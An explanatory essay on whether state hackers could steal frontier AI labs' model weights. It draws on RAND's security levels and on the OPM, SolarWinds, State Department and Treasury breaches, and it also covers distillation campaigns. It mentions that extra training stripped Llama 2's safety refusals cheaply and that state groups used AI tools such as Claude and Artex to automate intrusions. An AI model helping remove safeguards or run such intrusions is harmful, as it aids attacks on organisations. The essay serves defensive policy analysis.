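# How frontier AI labs differ from breached government agencies as targets for state hackers

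## The argument from breached agencies to AI labs

Frontier AI labs are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. The most valuable thing such a company holds is a large file of numbers, the weights of its best model, and a foreign government might well want a copy. Governments already use hackers to take secrets from one another. Chinese hackers copied millions of security-clearance files from the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the federal government's staff records, and Russian hackers got into the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security. People who doubt that AI companies can keep their weights from a capable state often point to break-ins like these. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

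1. State hackers broke into agencies that had money, expertise and strong reasons to protect their secrets.
2. AI labs defend themselves no better than those agencies did.
3. So a state that is determined to steal a lab's weights can do it.

Sella Nevo gave a short version of the argument in a podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). He is the lead author of *Securing AI Model Weights*, a guide for labs and policymakers from the American nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024). In the interview, he said that computer systems have millions of components, most of which their owners have never heard of. As a result, he said, Iran's secret nuclear programme was breached and "most US national security agencies failed to prevent breaches". He concluded that security against dedicated, well-funded attackers is very hard, which is a weaker claim than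 line 3 above.

Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, went further in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024). He cited Chinese thefts of fighter-jet designs and clearance files to argue that advanced states can compromise almost any target, though the resources required force them to be selective. He expected that they had already stolen from AI companies, but named no instance. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a longer list of state hacking feats to argue that labs can withstand such attacks only with government help. This remedy is slightly odd, since the US government is one of the victims on the list, but Aschenbrenner answers that a government can vet staff intensively and threaten leakers with prison, which companies cannot. If he is right, line 2 is too simple, because agencies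 and labs differ in how hard they are to steal from.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (March 2025), Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, accepted that labs could not then stop a capable state but denied that this had to stay true. He coined "security doomer" for people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. He conceded that attackers need to succeed only once, that the sabotage of Iran's Natanz enrichment plant reportedly cost about a billion dollars, and that labs compete too closely for any of them to accept a measure that halved the speed of its research.

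Brundage disagrees about weights in particular. They are large, and almost nobody, including most of a lab's own researchers, needs direct access to them to use the model. Engineers can therefore limit what passes through a data centre's cables, making it resemble a deep vault with a few well-understood channels for legitimate traffic. He notes that most damaging hacks exploit faulty software or trick people rather than break into a vault. He sets the modest goal of making the weights cost much more to steal than an equivalent model costs to train.

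Brundage also points to secrets that people do manage to keep, such as nuclear weapons and the private keys behind encrypted internet traffic, which billions of people rely on every day. The keys are the more relevant comparison because they show that a secret can be in constant use without leaking. But a private key is tiny and can stay inside one special-purpose device, while the weights of a popular model have to sit in many machines that answer users around the clock. The comparison would be better if a similar device existed for AI models, but RAND was still recommending in 2024 that someone develop one. Brundage writes, "I have yet to see an argument as to why it's impossible". He gives reasons to think weight security is achievable with shared research and government leadership, but he doesn't show that labs will pay for it.

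### What weights are, and why a copy is enough

A language model converts text into numbers and combines them with a huge set of stored numbers, called weights, to predict the next piece of text. The weights start out close to random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the predictions are good. They are the product of everything the company spent on chips, data and research. In 2024, RAND cited estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are fragments of words.

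That gap makes a copy so attractive. A thief who has the weights needs only chips and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculation) to run the model. It may be possible to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The company has no control over the stolen copy. It watches for misuse on its own servers, which the thief does not use. Training can also teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but more training undoes this. For example, Ladish's research group stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

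Someone who steals an aircraft design still has to build the aircraft, whereas stolen weights can be used at once, though their value may fade. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the recipe for making them. In the full interview transcript published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), however, Nevo worried most about someone using a model to do something terrible. That danger would hardly shrink if the company had a better model a few months later.

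Besides weights, labs hold algorithmic insights worth stealing, which are the methods and design know-how used to build a model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a company can gather its weights on a few secured servers, whereas insights are spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Some are short enough to leak in a phone call. A rival can also gain some of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. Brundage expects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much. The argument from breached agencies could therefore still hold for know-how even if it fails for weights.

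A lab cannot keep its weights offline, because it needs them to serve customers. Running a trained model is called inference, and inference servers hold the weights and use them to answer users. Most of the egress, or outgoing data, from these servers is ordinary answers. Hackers often try to make exfiltration, the movement of stolen data out of a victim's network, resemble legitimate traffic. In the SolarWinds campaign, Russian hackers got into many organisations through a software update and disguised their messages as the software's normal ones.

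### RAND's scales for attackers and defences

"A state could steal it" can mean anything from a casual attempt by a few officers to a national effort. RAND therefore sorted attacks into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and paired each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. The figures below, reprinted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Typical case | Matching defence |
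|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Criminals looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Crime syndicates; also insiders, who have less money but start with access | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, one year | $10 million | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | SL4 |
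| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few operations a leading state cares about most | SL5 |

A system reaches a security level if it can probably stop most attacks of the matching kind. RAND is more cautious about the top level, describing an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. Attackers at the two highest levels also have things no criminal can buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications in bulk.

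The scale ranks operations, so the same country can appear at more than one level. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, where the budget is a hundred times larger. If a state breached an agency with a routine operation, a lab that became a top priority would face a far stronger attack than the agency did. A lab that is a low priority, however, might never face the level of effort that breached a better-defended target.

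In mid-2024, RAND judged that protecting internet-connected models from the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible", and that developing and installing the missing defences might take around five years. It said that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice would not be enough, and that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. RAND was judging the tools available at the time, and its assessment gives no reason to think the problem is insoluble.

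It is also an expert judgement on which experts disagree. RAND's team interviewed 32 people, including security staff from frontier AI companies and government specialists. They largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do, but not about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In the interview Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo rejected both extremes. He said that known breaches show ordinary good practice is not enough, but that states are also known to have failed to get some secrets they wanted. He cautioned against being "overly fatalistic", since each improvement raises the resources an attacker needs and so reduces the number of attackers who can succeed.

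Work on SL5, the top level, has advanced since then. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a purpose-built SL5 facility with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. The trade-off is limited connectivity and fixed software. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) is a first attempt at a written standard. Both are progress on what RAND found missing, but neither shows that any lab meets SL5, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier companies at roughly SL3.

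### Which differences matter

Most differences between agencies and labs are irrelevant to the analogy, because a difference weakens it only if it changes the chance that a theft succeeds. Agencies answer to Congress and labs to investors, for example, but that matters only if it affects how well they defend themselves. If a difference makes theft from labs easier, the comparison with breached agencies understates the risk to labs.

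Four factors determine that chance:

- the effort the attacker makes, in people, money and time;
- the chance of getting in at all;
- the chance of reaching the weights after getting in;
- the chance of removing a copy before the defender responds.

For a given level of effort, the last three multiply:

P(theft) = P(entry) × P(reaching the weights, given entry) × P(removal, given reach)

A hypothetical example shows why it helps to consider entry, search and removal separately. Suppose hackers have a 90% chance of getting into an agency, an 80% chance of then reaching its files and a 90% chance of getting them out. The theft succeeds about 65% of the time. If a lab is just as easy to enter and search, but removal works only 10% of the time, the overall chance drops to about 7%, although anyone counting break-ins would rate the two as equally insecure. If the attacker then puts in enough effort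 to raise the chance of removal to 50%, the overall chance rises to 36%.

Two things complicate this sum. First, defences can fail together. Security engineers stack several layers so that an intruder who beats one still faces the next, but this works less well against a state that holds 50 or 100 zero-days, which are software flaws that the makers do not yet know about. Such a state may be able to break every layer, so RAND calls for four independent layers at SL4 and eight at SL5. Second, a thief can choose among routes. RAND lists 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and warns that strength against one kind does not make up for weakness against another. The chance of theft therefore depends on the attacker's best route. A lab might tightly restrict the data leaving its main data centre and gain nothing, because a less protected copy of the weights sits somewhere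 else.

The public record of breaches leaves out most successful state attacks. Several national security experts told RAND that the great majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The record probably leaves out an even larger share of failed attacks, since hackers who give up have no reason to announce it and the target may never notice. RAND rightly concludes from the missing successes that the record understates what states can do, but without the failures nobody can work out how often a determined state succeeds.

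Past breaches show that state hackers get into agencies. They are much weaker evidence about the next two steps, reaching a particular asset and taking it, because a "breach" may mean anything from one infected computer to the loss of everything. The SolarWinds hackers had roughly 14 months of undetected access and copied documents from the Pentagon, but Nevo stressed to Rodriguez and Harris that they did not have access to everything there, and victims rarely disclose exactly what they lost. The Office of Personnel Management breach is a clearer case. Hackers reached the files they would have wanted most and took some 22 million records, which is evidence about all three steps, at least for an asset of that kind.

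## How four government systems were breached

Victims rarely disclose much, but four breaches of US government systems are fairly well documented: the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) in 2014 and 2015, the SolarWinds campaign of 2020, the State Department's email in 2023 and the Treasury in 2024. In all four, the hackers worked remotely, unlike the employees and contractors who carried secrets out of the NSA and the CIA. The details matter because a lab could be vulnerable to one of these attacks and safe from another.

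### The Office of Personnel Management, 2014 to 2015

Besides keeping staff records, OPM ran the background investigations behind most federal security clearances. Its files recorded applicants' debts, drug use and mental health treatment. Much of this data sat on legacy systems, meaning old hardware or software that is hard to update or secure. Credit Union Times (2015) quoted an analysis that traced the systems to the 1970s, with mainframe programs written in COBOL, a language from around 1960. OPM installed new security software in spring 2015, but according to eWeek's *Inspector Finds Efforts to Assess, Fix OPM Data Breach in Disarray*, it covered only part of the network because the old mainframes were incompatible with it. At a House Oversight Committee hearing (2015), chairman Jason Chaffetz said roughly 80% of the $577 million OPM had spent on IT since 2008 had gone to legacy systems.

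Republican majority staff of the House Oversight Committee wrote the fullest account of the breach, *The OPM Data Breach* (2016). The committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) dates the hackers' first known access to July 2012. Nobody noticed until March 2014, when the government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, told OPM that data was leaving its network. OPM decided to watch the hackers for a while to find out what they were after, and during that time they copied documents describing the systems that held the background files. A member of the response team told investigators that these documents might have included account names, machine names and network addresses.

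OPM threw this intruder out on 27 May 2014, in an operation it called the Big Bang, after seeing them load keystroke-recording software onto the computers of several database administrators. OPM had missed a second intruder, according to the committee's report as described by Krebs on Security (2016), a security news site. On 7 May, someone had logged in with the credentials of KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background investigations, and installed a back door that the Big Bang did not remove.

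A stolen password was enough to log in because 99% of OPM's users needed nothing else, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). Federal rules had long required a second proof of identity. The second intruder moved through the network for about two months and probably reached the mainframe in June. In July and August they took the background investigation files, which covered 21.5 million people. In December they moved from OPM's network into an Interior Department data centre that stored OPM data, and took personnel records on 4.2 million current and former employees. They apparently took fingerprint data on or around 26 March 2015. That September, OPM (2015) raised its count of people whose fingerprints were stolen to 5.6 million after finding more in archived records.

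A contractor on OPM's security team raised the alarm on 15 April 2015 after noticing traffic to opmsecurity.org. The domain sounded official, but someone had registered it under the name Steve Rogers, Captain America's real name. By then, the second intruder had been inside for over eleven months and had finished stealing data. CyTech, a vendor that the *Wall Street Journal* credited with discovering the breach during a product demonstration, gave that demonstration on 21 April, six days after the first alert.

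Investigators counted the people affected but not the amount of data taken, so the size of the theft is very uncertain. The background files would total about 215 gigabytes at 10 kilobytes a person, and more than 21 terabytes at one megabyte a person. OPM began logging traffic in and out of the background investigation system only in March 2014, about 17 months after the first known access, so nobody can tell what the hackers touched in those months.

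The stolen OPM files were valuable because they could help expose CIA officers. The CIA ran its own background checks, so its officers were missing from OPM's data, and anyone posted to an embassy as a diplomat but absent from the files might be a spy. Krebs on Security cites a *Washington Post* report that the CIA withdrew a number of officers from Beijing as a result. Most observers blame the breach on hackers working with the Chinese government, though Chaffetz declined to name a country.

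How much old technology was to blame for the OPM breach is disputed. OPM spent only about $7 million a year on cybersecurity in this period, and its mainframes were hard to protect. But the committee's majority staff called the breach "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology" and concluded that a second login factor would have stopped the intruder's continued access. Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, thought they had underplayed the role of contractors, whose security obligations he considered inadequate. Old systems made OPM's position worse, but both criticisms would apply to an organisation with new ones. The login that let the second intruder in would have worked on a modern network with the same rules.

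After the breach, OPM installed a data loss prevention system, which blocks sensitive information such as Social Security numbers from leaving the network without authorisation. The system filters data by content and does not limit how much can leave, and a thief can often get past this kind of filter by encrypting the data first.

### The SolarWinds campaign, 2020

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software lets administrators monitor all the machines on a network, which requires broad access to those machines. *Cybersecurity* (2022), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), notes that the US government used Orion widely. Orion was a current commercial product with regular updates, not a legacy system.

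Hackers from Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into SolarWinds and inserted a back door into Orion updates before the company signed and shipped them. A digital signature shows that an update comes from its maker, so the updates passed that check. By SolarWinds' count, fewer than 18,000 customers installed a tainted version. The hackers pursued a small fraction of them and, according to the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022), gained access to the networks of nine federal agencies.

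The back door came in an update to Orion, so customers who followed the standard security advice to install updates promptly received it, while those who neglected updates may have escaped.

Tainted updates started reaching SolarWinds customers in March 2020, and by this route the hackers had about nine months in the agencies before anyone caught them. The usually quoted figure of about 14 months of undetected access includes the time they spent inside SolarWinds preparing. FireEye, a private security company, discovered the campaign in December 2020 when it investigated a theft from its own network and traced the intruders back to the Orion update. No federal agency had identified the campaign by then.

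The hackers read email and copied documents, but the government has never published how many files or gigabytes they took. More than a year after the discovery, Carolyn Maloney, then chair of the House Oversight Committee, said the government still had significant gaps in its ability to respond to advanced attacks.

The published accounts mention no limit on how much data an agency's Orion server could send out. Blocking the server's outside connections would have been simpler and helped more, because the back door could do nothing until it had contacted its operators over the internet. Software that monitors an internal network has little need for such connections.

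### State Department email, 2023

The State Department kept its email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud service, so the hackers who stole it in 2023 didn't have to break into the department's own machines. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the most thorough public account of any of the four cases. The Board was a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major incidents for the Department of Homeland Security.

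When someone logs in to an email service like this, an identity system issues a token, a digital pass that it signs with a secret key. The email service checks the signature before letting the holder in. Anyone with the key can therefore create valid tokens for other people's accounts without their passwords. A Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had obtained such a key, which Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts.

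Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it still worked in 2023. Staff replaced keys by hand in the company's consumer identity system, which was more than 20 years old. They stopped altogether in 2021 after the manual process led to a major outage, and Microsoft had no automatic alerts for the age of active keys. A consumer key also should not have opened government mailboxes, but Microsoft had begun listing consumer and corporate keys in one place without properly updating the code that distinguished them. As a result, Storm-0558 could open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

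Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a secret quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the most likely source was a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when it fails. It later admitted to the Board that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct its public statement until March 2024. Microsoft also suspects a link to a 2021 intrusion, though there is no direct evidence of one. In that intrusion, the same group got into Microsoft's corporate network through the compromised computer of an engineer whose company Microsoft had recently bought.

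Brundage points out that people do keep private keys secret. A signing key is the same kind of secret, and the Board described such keys as a cloud provider's "crown jewels". Microsoft, one of the richest technology companies in the world, lost one and could not work out how. The Board still judged the intrusion preventable, partly because other cloud providers already had security controls that Microsoft lacked. So the case is better evidence that Microsoft was careless than that keys are impossible to protect.

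The first known access to email was on 15 May 2023. The logs went back only 30 days, so access may have started earlier. State's security staff noticed something odd on 15 June. The next day, a custom alert called Big Yellow Taxi, which compared how applications were reading mailboxes with their usual pattern, went off several times. The activity could have passed for normal, and the alert had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft, which had not noticed the intrusion.

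The State Department could build the alert only because it paid for a premium licence that included the necessary log. Few if any other victims had that licence. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft first dated the theft to 21 June, then found that it had begun by 6 June. Commerce could not check either date because it had no logs from before the warning.

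Storm-0558 got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, where it targeted staff preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. The Board doesn't give the size of the stolen data, but if the average email took up 100 kilobytes, the State Department emails would total about 6 gigabytes.

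The hackers' own caution seems to have limited the theft. Microsoft believes that they chose their targets selectively to lower the risk of detection, and the Board adds that they probably put valuable and urgent material first. The Board's account of the intrusion describes logs and alerts but no limit on how much mail someone with a valid pass could download. When Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, the group switched almost at once to phishing (tricking users into giving up access).

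### The Treasury, 2024

BeyondTrust sells software that lets support staff control a user's computer remotely to fix a problem. The Treasury's headquarters offices used a cloud version. The Treasury Department (2024) told senators in a letter on 30 December 2024 that hackers had obtained a key BeyondTrust used to secure this service. With the key, they overrode the service's security, used its ordinary remote-access function to get into some employees' workstations, and opened documents kept there. The product was modern, and the Treasury did not blame old equipment for the breach.

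BeyondTrust was the first to notice, detecting suspicious activity on 2 December and confirming a breach on 5 December, according to the news report *Chinese Hackers Breach US Treasury Through Third-Party Security Provider*. It told the Treasury on 8 December. The letter does not give the date of the hackers' first access, so it does not show how long they had been inside. TechTarget (2024) reported that BeyondTrust's advisory described suspicious activity affecting a limited number of customers.

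The Treasury described the loss as "certain unclassified documents", without giving a number or volume. Members of the Senate Banking Committee wrote back asking for the type and extent of the information. Government Executive (2025) relayed a *Washington Post* report that the hackers had also reached the Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers economic sanctions. If so, even unclassified papers could have been valuable to China, whose state hackers the Treasury blamed. The department said it had no evidence of continued access, and credited earlier security spending for the detailed logs that helped its response. Its letter did not mention any limit on outgoing data, but the letter was short and might well have left one out.

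US officials have since disclosed bigger intrusions, but in less detail. In August 2026 they described a Chinese campaign, which CP24's *U.S. says Chinese hackers hit hospitals, NASA, Senate and more* (2026) reports had "compromised or attacked" agencies including NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Justice and Energy departments. ABC News' *FBI says Chinese hacking group targeted government agencies, hospitals and military* (2026) adds the National Institutes of Health. Neither report separates the agencies that lost data from those that were only attacked.

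In December 2026, the *New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China had probably broken into systems used by the CIA and the FBI. The CIA system was an unclassified one for analysing publicly available information, and the FBI system was the National Crime Information Center, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). The hackers are thought to have used Artex, an AI tool built for defence and adapted for attack. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) explains that Artex can automate intrusions and let its users target several organisations at once. RAND's scale measures attackers partly in people and months, but a tool like this could let a small team do work that used to take a much larger one. How long the hackers were inside and how much they took is not yet known, so the Treasury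 case is more useful for now.

### What the four cases share

| Case | System and age | Way in | Time before discovery | What the hackers took | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM, 2014–15 | Partly 1970s-era mainframes | A contractor's password | Over 11 months for the second intruder; 33 months from first known access | Files on 21.5 million people, 4.2 million personnel records, 5.6 million people's fingerprints; bytes unknown | A contractor on OPM's security team |
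| SolarWinds, 2020 | Current commercial software | A tainted update from the maker | About 9 months from the first tainted updates | Email and documents from several agencies; total unpublished | FireEye, a private company that was also a victim |
| State email, 2023 | Modern cloud email with a login system over 20 years old | Passes forged with Microsoft's stolen key | About a month, possibly longer | About 60,000 State Department emails; bytes unknown | The State Department |
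| Treasury, 2024 | Current cloud support service | BeyondTrust's stolen key | Start date not given in the Treasury's letter | Some unclassified documents; number not given in the letter | BeyondTrust |

Old systems were central only to the OPM breach. Microsoft's ageing login system contributed to the State Department theft, but the flaw that let a consumer key open government mailboxes came from a newer change. Replacing old computers would not have stopped the SolarWinds or Treasury intrusions. These cases are therefore less reassuring for a young company with up-to-date equipment than it might expect.

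In all four breaches, the hackers reached the data through a supplier. They had a contractor's password, a software maker's genuine update or a vendor's key, and the agency's systems treated them as legitimate. AI labs also buy software, rent cloud computers and hire contractors, so hackers could reach them in much the same way. The agencies often depended on outsiders to discover the breaches, because they could not see inside their suppliers and an intruder with valid credentials looks much like a member of staff. The State Department did best because its security team looked for unusual behaviour by accounts that had already logged in.

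None of the four thefts is known to have reached a classified network. The government keeps its most sensitive secrets on separate systems, so these cases mostly show how well it protects email, personnel files and office documents. Its failure to protect them was still serious, since OPM's unclassified files were valuable enough to endanger spies. But the thefts are better evidence about a lab's office network than about servers it has deliberately isolated.

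There is also no sign of an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave per second or per day, in any of these cases. The evidence is firmest for OPM, which lost millions of people's files in bulk and added a content filter only afterwards. It is weakest for the Treasury, which has published so little. A cap might have helped at OPM if the files were large compared with the agency's normal traffic. At the State Department, a few gigabytes spread over a month would have been hard to tell from ordinary email use. A cap would not have kept Microsoft's signing key from leaving, because a key is only a few kilobytes.

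## What a state would want from an AI lab, and how hard it would try

Spies have tried to read the mail of foreign ministries and treasuries for centuries, but frontier labs have only recently had anything a state would want. Even a top cyber power can mount only a few top-priority (OC5) operations a year, so the comparison depends heavily on how hard a state would try. Intelligence services don't publish their priorities, so outsiders have to infer them from what hackers and officials do.

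### Where labs rank among a state's targets

The most direct sign of official Chinese interest comes from Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security and wrote about the risks of AI in a government journal in September 2026. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability and as risks to China's critical infrastructure. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. An intelligence service that fears a foreign model can find security flaws in its country's systems has an obvious reason to want a copy, at least so it can find the flaws first. However, Chen listed six risks, starting with the use of AI to spread political rumours. His article shows that he takes the models seriously, but it is weak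 evidence that his ministry is trying to steal them.

Hackers have also targeted AI policy experts outside the labs. A suspected Chinese group posed as a former White House official and as an Anthropic employee to steal these experts' logins, according to the security company Proofpoint (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). Policy experts have no access to model weights, but they may know what Washington plans to do about AI, so this looks like ordinary political espionage on a new subject.

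The clearest known theft from a leading AI company involved an employee. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with taking AI trade secrets and passing them to two firms in China. The alleged recipients were companies rather than an intelligence service.

Russian hackers seem to have focused on traditional targets rather than AI labs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to automate its spying. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian intelligence hackers behind the SolarWinds breach. Because the group worked through Claude, Anthropic could see its plans, which covered more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies,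 mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group did steal technology from private firms, including a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, which it spent several days taking apart. Anthropic mentions no AI lab among the targets. This suggests that labs had not displaced the traditional targets, though the evidence comes from only one group working in wartime, and a lab might not publish an attempt on itself.

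Anthropic reports that a single state operator, helped by AI, kept up a campaign against many victims, which would have taken a skilled team a year earlier. If a routine operation takes fewer people, a state can run more of them, so even a lab that is a fairly low priority could face one.

### No publicly known theft of weights

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of a state stealing the weights of a leading lab's model. In the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models through distillation, which needs only the models' answers. They did not allege that anyone had stolen weights, which would have been a more serious charge, though they might keep quiet about a theft to protect the source that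 told them of it.

Strong defences are a poor explanation for why no state is known to have stolen a lab's model weights. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report of 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, a level that should stop criminal gangs but not a state's routine operations. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own August risk report, Anthropic called state attackers who use new chains of zero-days "out of scope" for its current safeguards and said that no frontier developer meets that bar. So either a state has taken weights without the public finding out, or no state has yet made a serious and sustained attempt.

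A theft could quite possibly stay secret, because a thief can run stolen weights in private. Banerjee's short essay *Why Steal Model Weights?* points out that a state would suffer diplomatically if the world knew what it had done, so it would be unlikely to publish the model or sell public access to it. Public access could expose the theft, because a lab could recognise its own model if it had trained it beforehand to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase. The victim may stay quiet too. Brundage notes that a hack does a company no direct financial or reputational harm if the public never finds out.

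The lack of public reports of stolen weights is stronger evidence against a theft if such thefts usually become public. Suppose you initially think there is a 30% chance that a state already has a leading model's weights. If 80% of such thefts would be public by now, hearing of none should lower your estimate to about 8%. If only 20% would be public, it should fall only to about 26%. These numbers are invented, but the lower disclosure rate seems closer to the truth, because the hackers who took the OPM files went unnoticed for more than eleven months, and stolen weights can be used much more discreetly than those files.

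The distillation campaigns are a slightly better clue. A company that had a US model's weights could generate as much training data as its chips allowed, without fake accounts. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies were still collecting answers from the newest American models in mid-2026, which suggests that those companies did not have the weights. An intelligence service could still have a copy that it does not share with industry.

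### Weights, insights and answers

If labs are as exposed as these assessments imply, a state might have held back because it can get much of what it wants with less effort. A lab has three main things worth stealing, and they differ in what else a thief would need to use them.

| Target | What it gives the thief | What the thief still needs | Where the lab keeps it | Nearest equivalent in the agency breaches |
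|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole model, ready to run | Chips to run it | Servers that a company can isolate | OPM's bulk files, loosely |
| Algorithmic insights | Better models of its own, possibly for several generations | Chips, data and skilled engineers | Code, documents, messages and people's heads | Emails and office documents |
| Answers | Part of the model's ability | A model of its own to train, and chips | Sent to any customer who asks | Text documents, but with no break-in |

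Insights can be worth more than any single model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who had learned the technique before its inventors published it would not have gained a model, but the spy's country could have improved every language model it trained from then on. The same report gives a rough measure of what methods are worth in general. From 2012 to 2023, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. By that measure, a developer whose methods are a year out of date would gain about as much from catching up as from tripling its stock of chips. That would appeal to Chinese companies, because US export controls restrict their supply of advanced chips.

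A stolen insight is worth more to some states than to others. A country can't use a training recipe without the chips and engineers to follow it, although it could sell the recipe to a country that has them. A rival can also infer part of a model's design without stealing anything, from the model's published test results or the speed of its answers.

Stealing insights is also close to what state hackers already do to agencies. They read mail, copy documents and log in with other people's passwords, and a lab's office network holds the same kind of material. They can also talk to staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who rated recruiting staff or eliciting information from them as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. A state could probably get many insights with a routine operation, so breaches of agencies are a fair guide to how a lab might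 lose its methods.

Banerjee argues that stealing a model's weights would reveal its architecture but little else about how the lab trained it. The exception is a model trained on the lab's internal documents, since a thief could learn the lab's secrets by asking the model about them. But he suspects that anyone able to steal the weights would have learned many of the secrets in the process.

### What the 2026 advisory says about distillation

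Distillation doesn't require a break-in. A developer needs only a stronger model and many questions for it to answer in the area the developer wants to improve. The most useful answers include the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning as well as the final result. Many developers distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones, and the American agencies accept that this is legitimate. They accuse the Chinese companies of breaking the labs' terms of use and getting around their restrictions to distil the labs' models.

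In an advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024 from versions of Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The companies bought access through a grey market of middlemen called "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. When a lab blocked one route, their software switched to another. According to the advisory, Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The agencies concluded that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy.

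Billions of tokens is a modest amount of data. A billion tokens of English text takes up about 4 gigabytes, compared with a rough estimate of 6 gigabytes for the emails stolen from the State Department. In size, a model's answers are much more like an agency's documents than like the model's weights, and the lab sends the answers out itself.

In a similar accusation, Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Defense One (2026). OpenAI told members of Congress that month that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models using new, disguised methods. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (The Hacker News, 2026) puts the number of companies at seven, one more than the agencies named.

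The agencies' advisory is a weak guide to which models were trained on which others' outputs. It says DeepSeek used a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025. Neither could have contributed to the original R1, which was released in January 2025. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. Neither slip undermines the general charge, which several companies had made independently.

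Chinese commentators reject the framing. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian calls distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". The advisory agrees that distillation is widely adopted, but that does not answer the claim about tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts.

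The campaigns are less clear evidence about the Chinese state. The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that the government directed them. The campaigns show how badly Chinese developers want the capabilities of American models, but not where Chinese intelligence ranks the labs as hacking targets.

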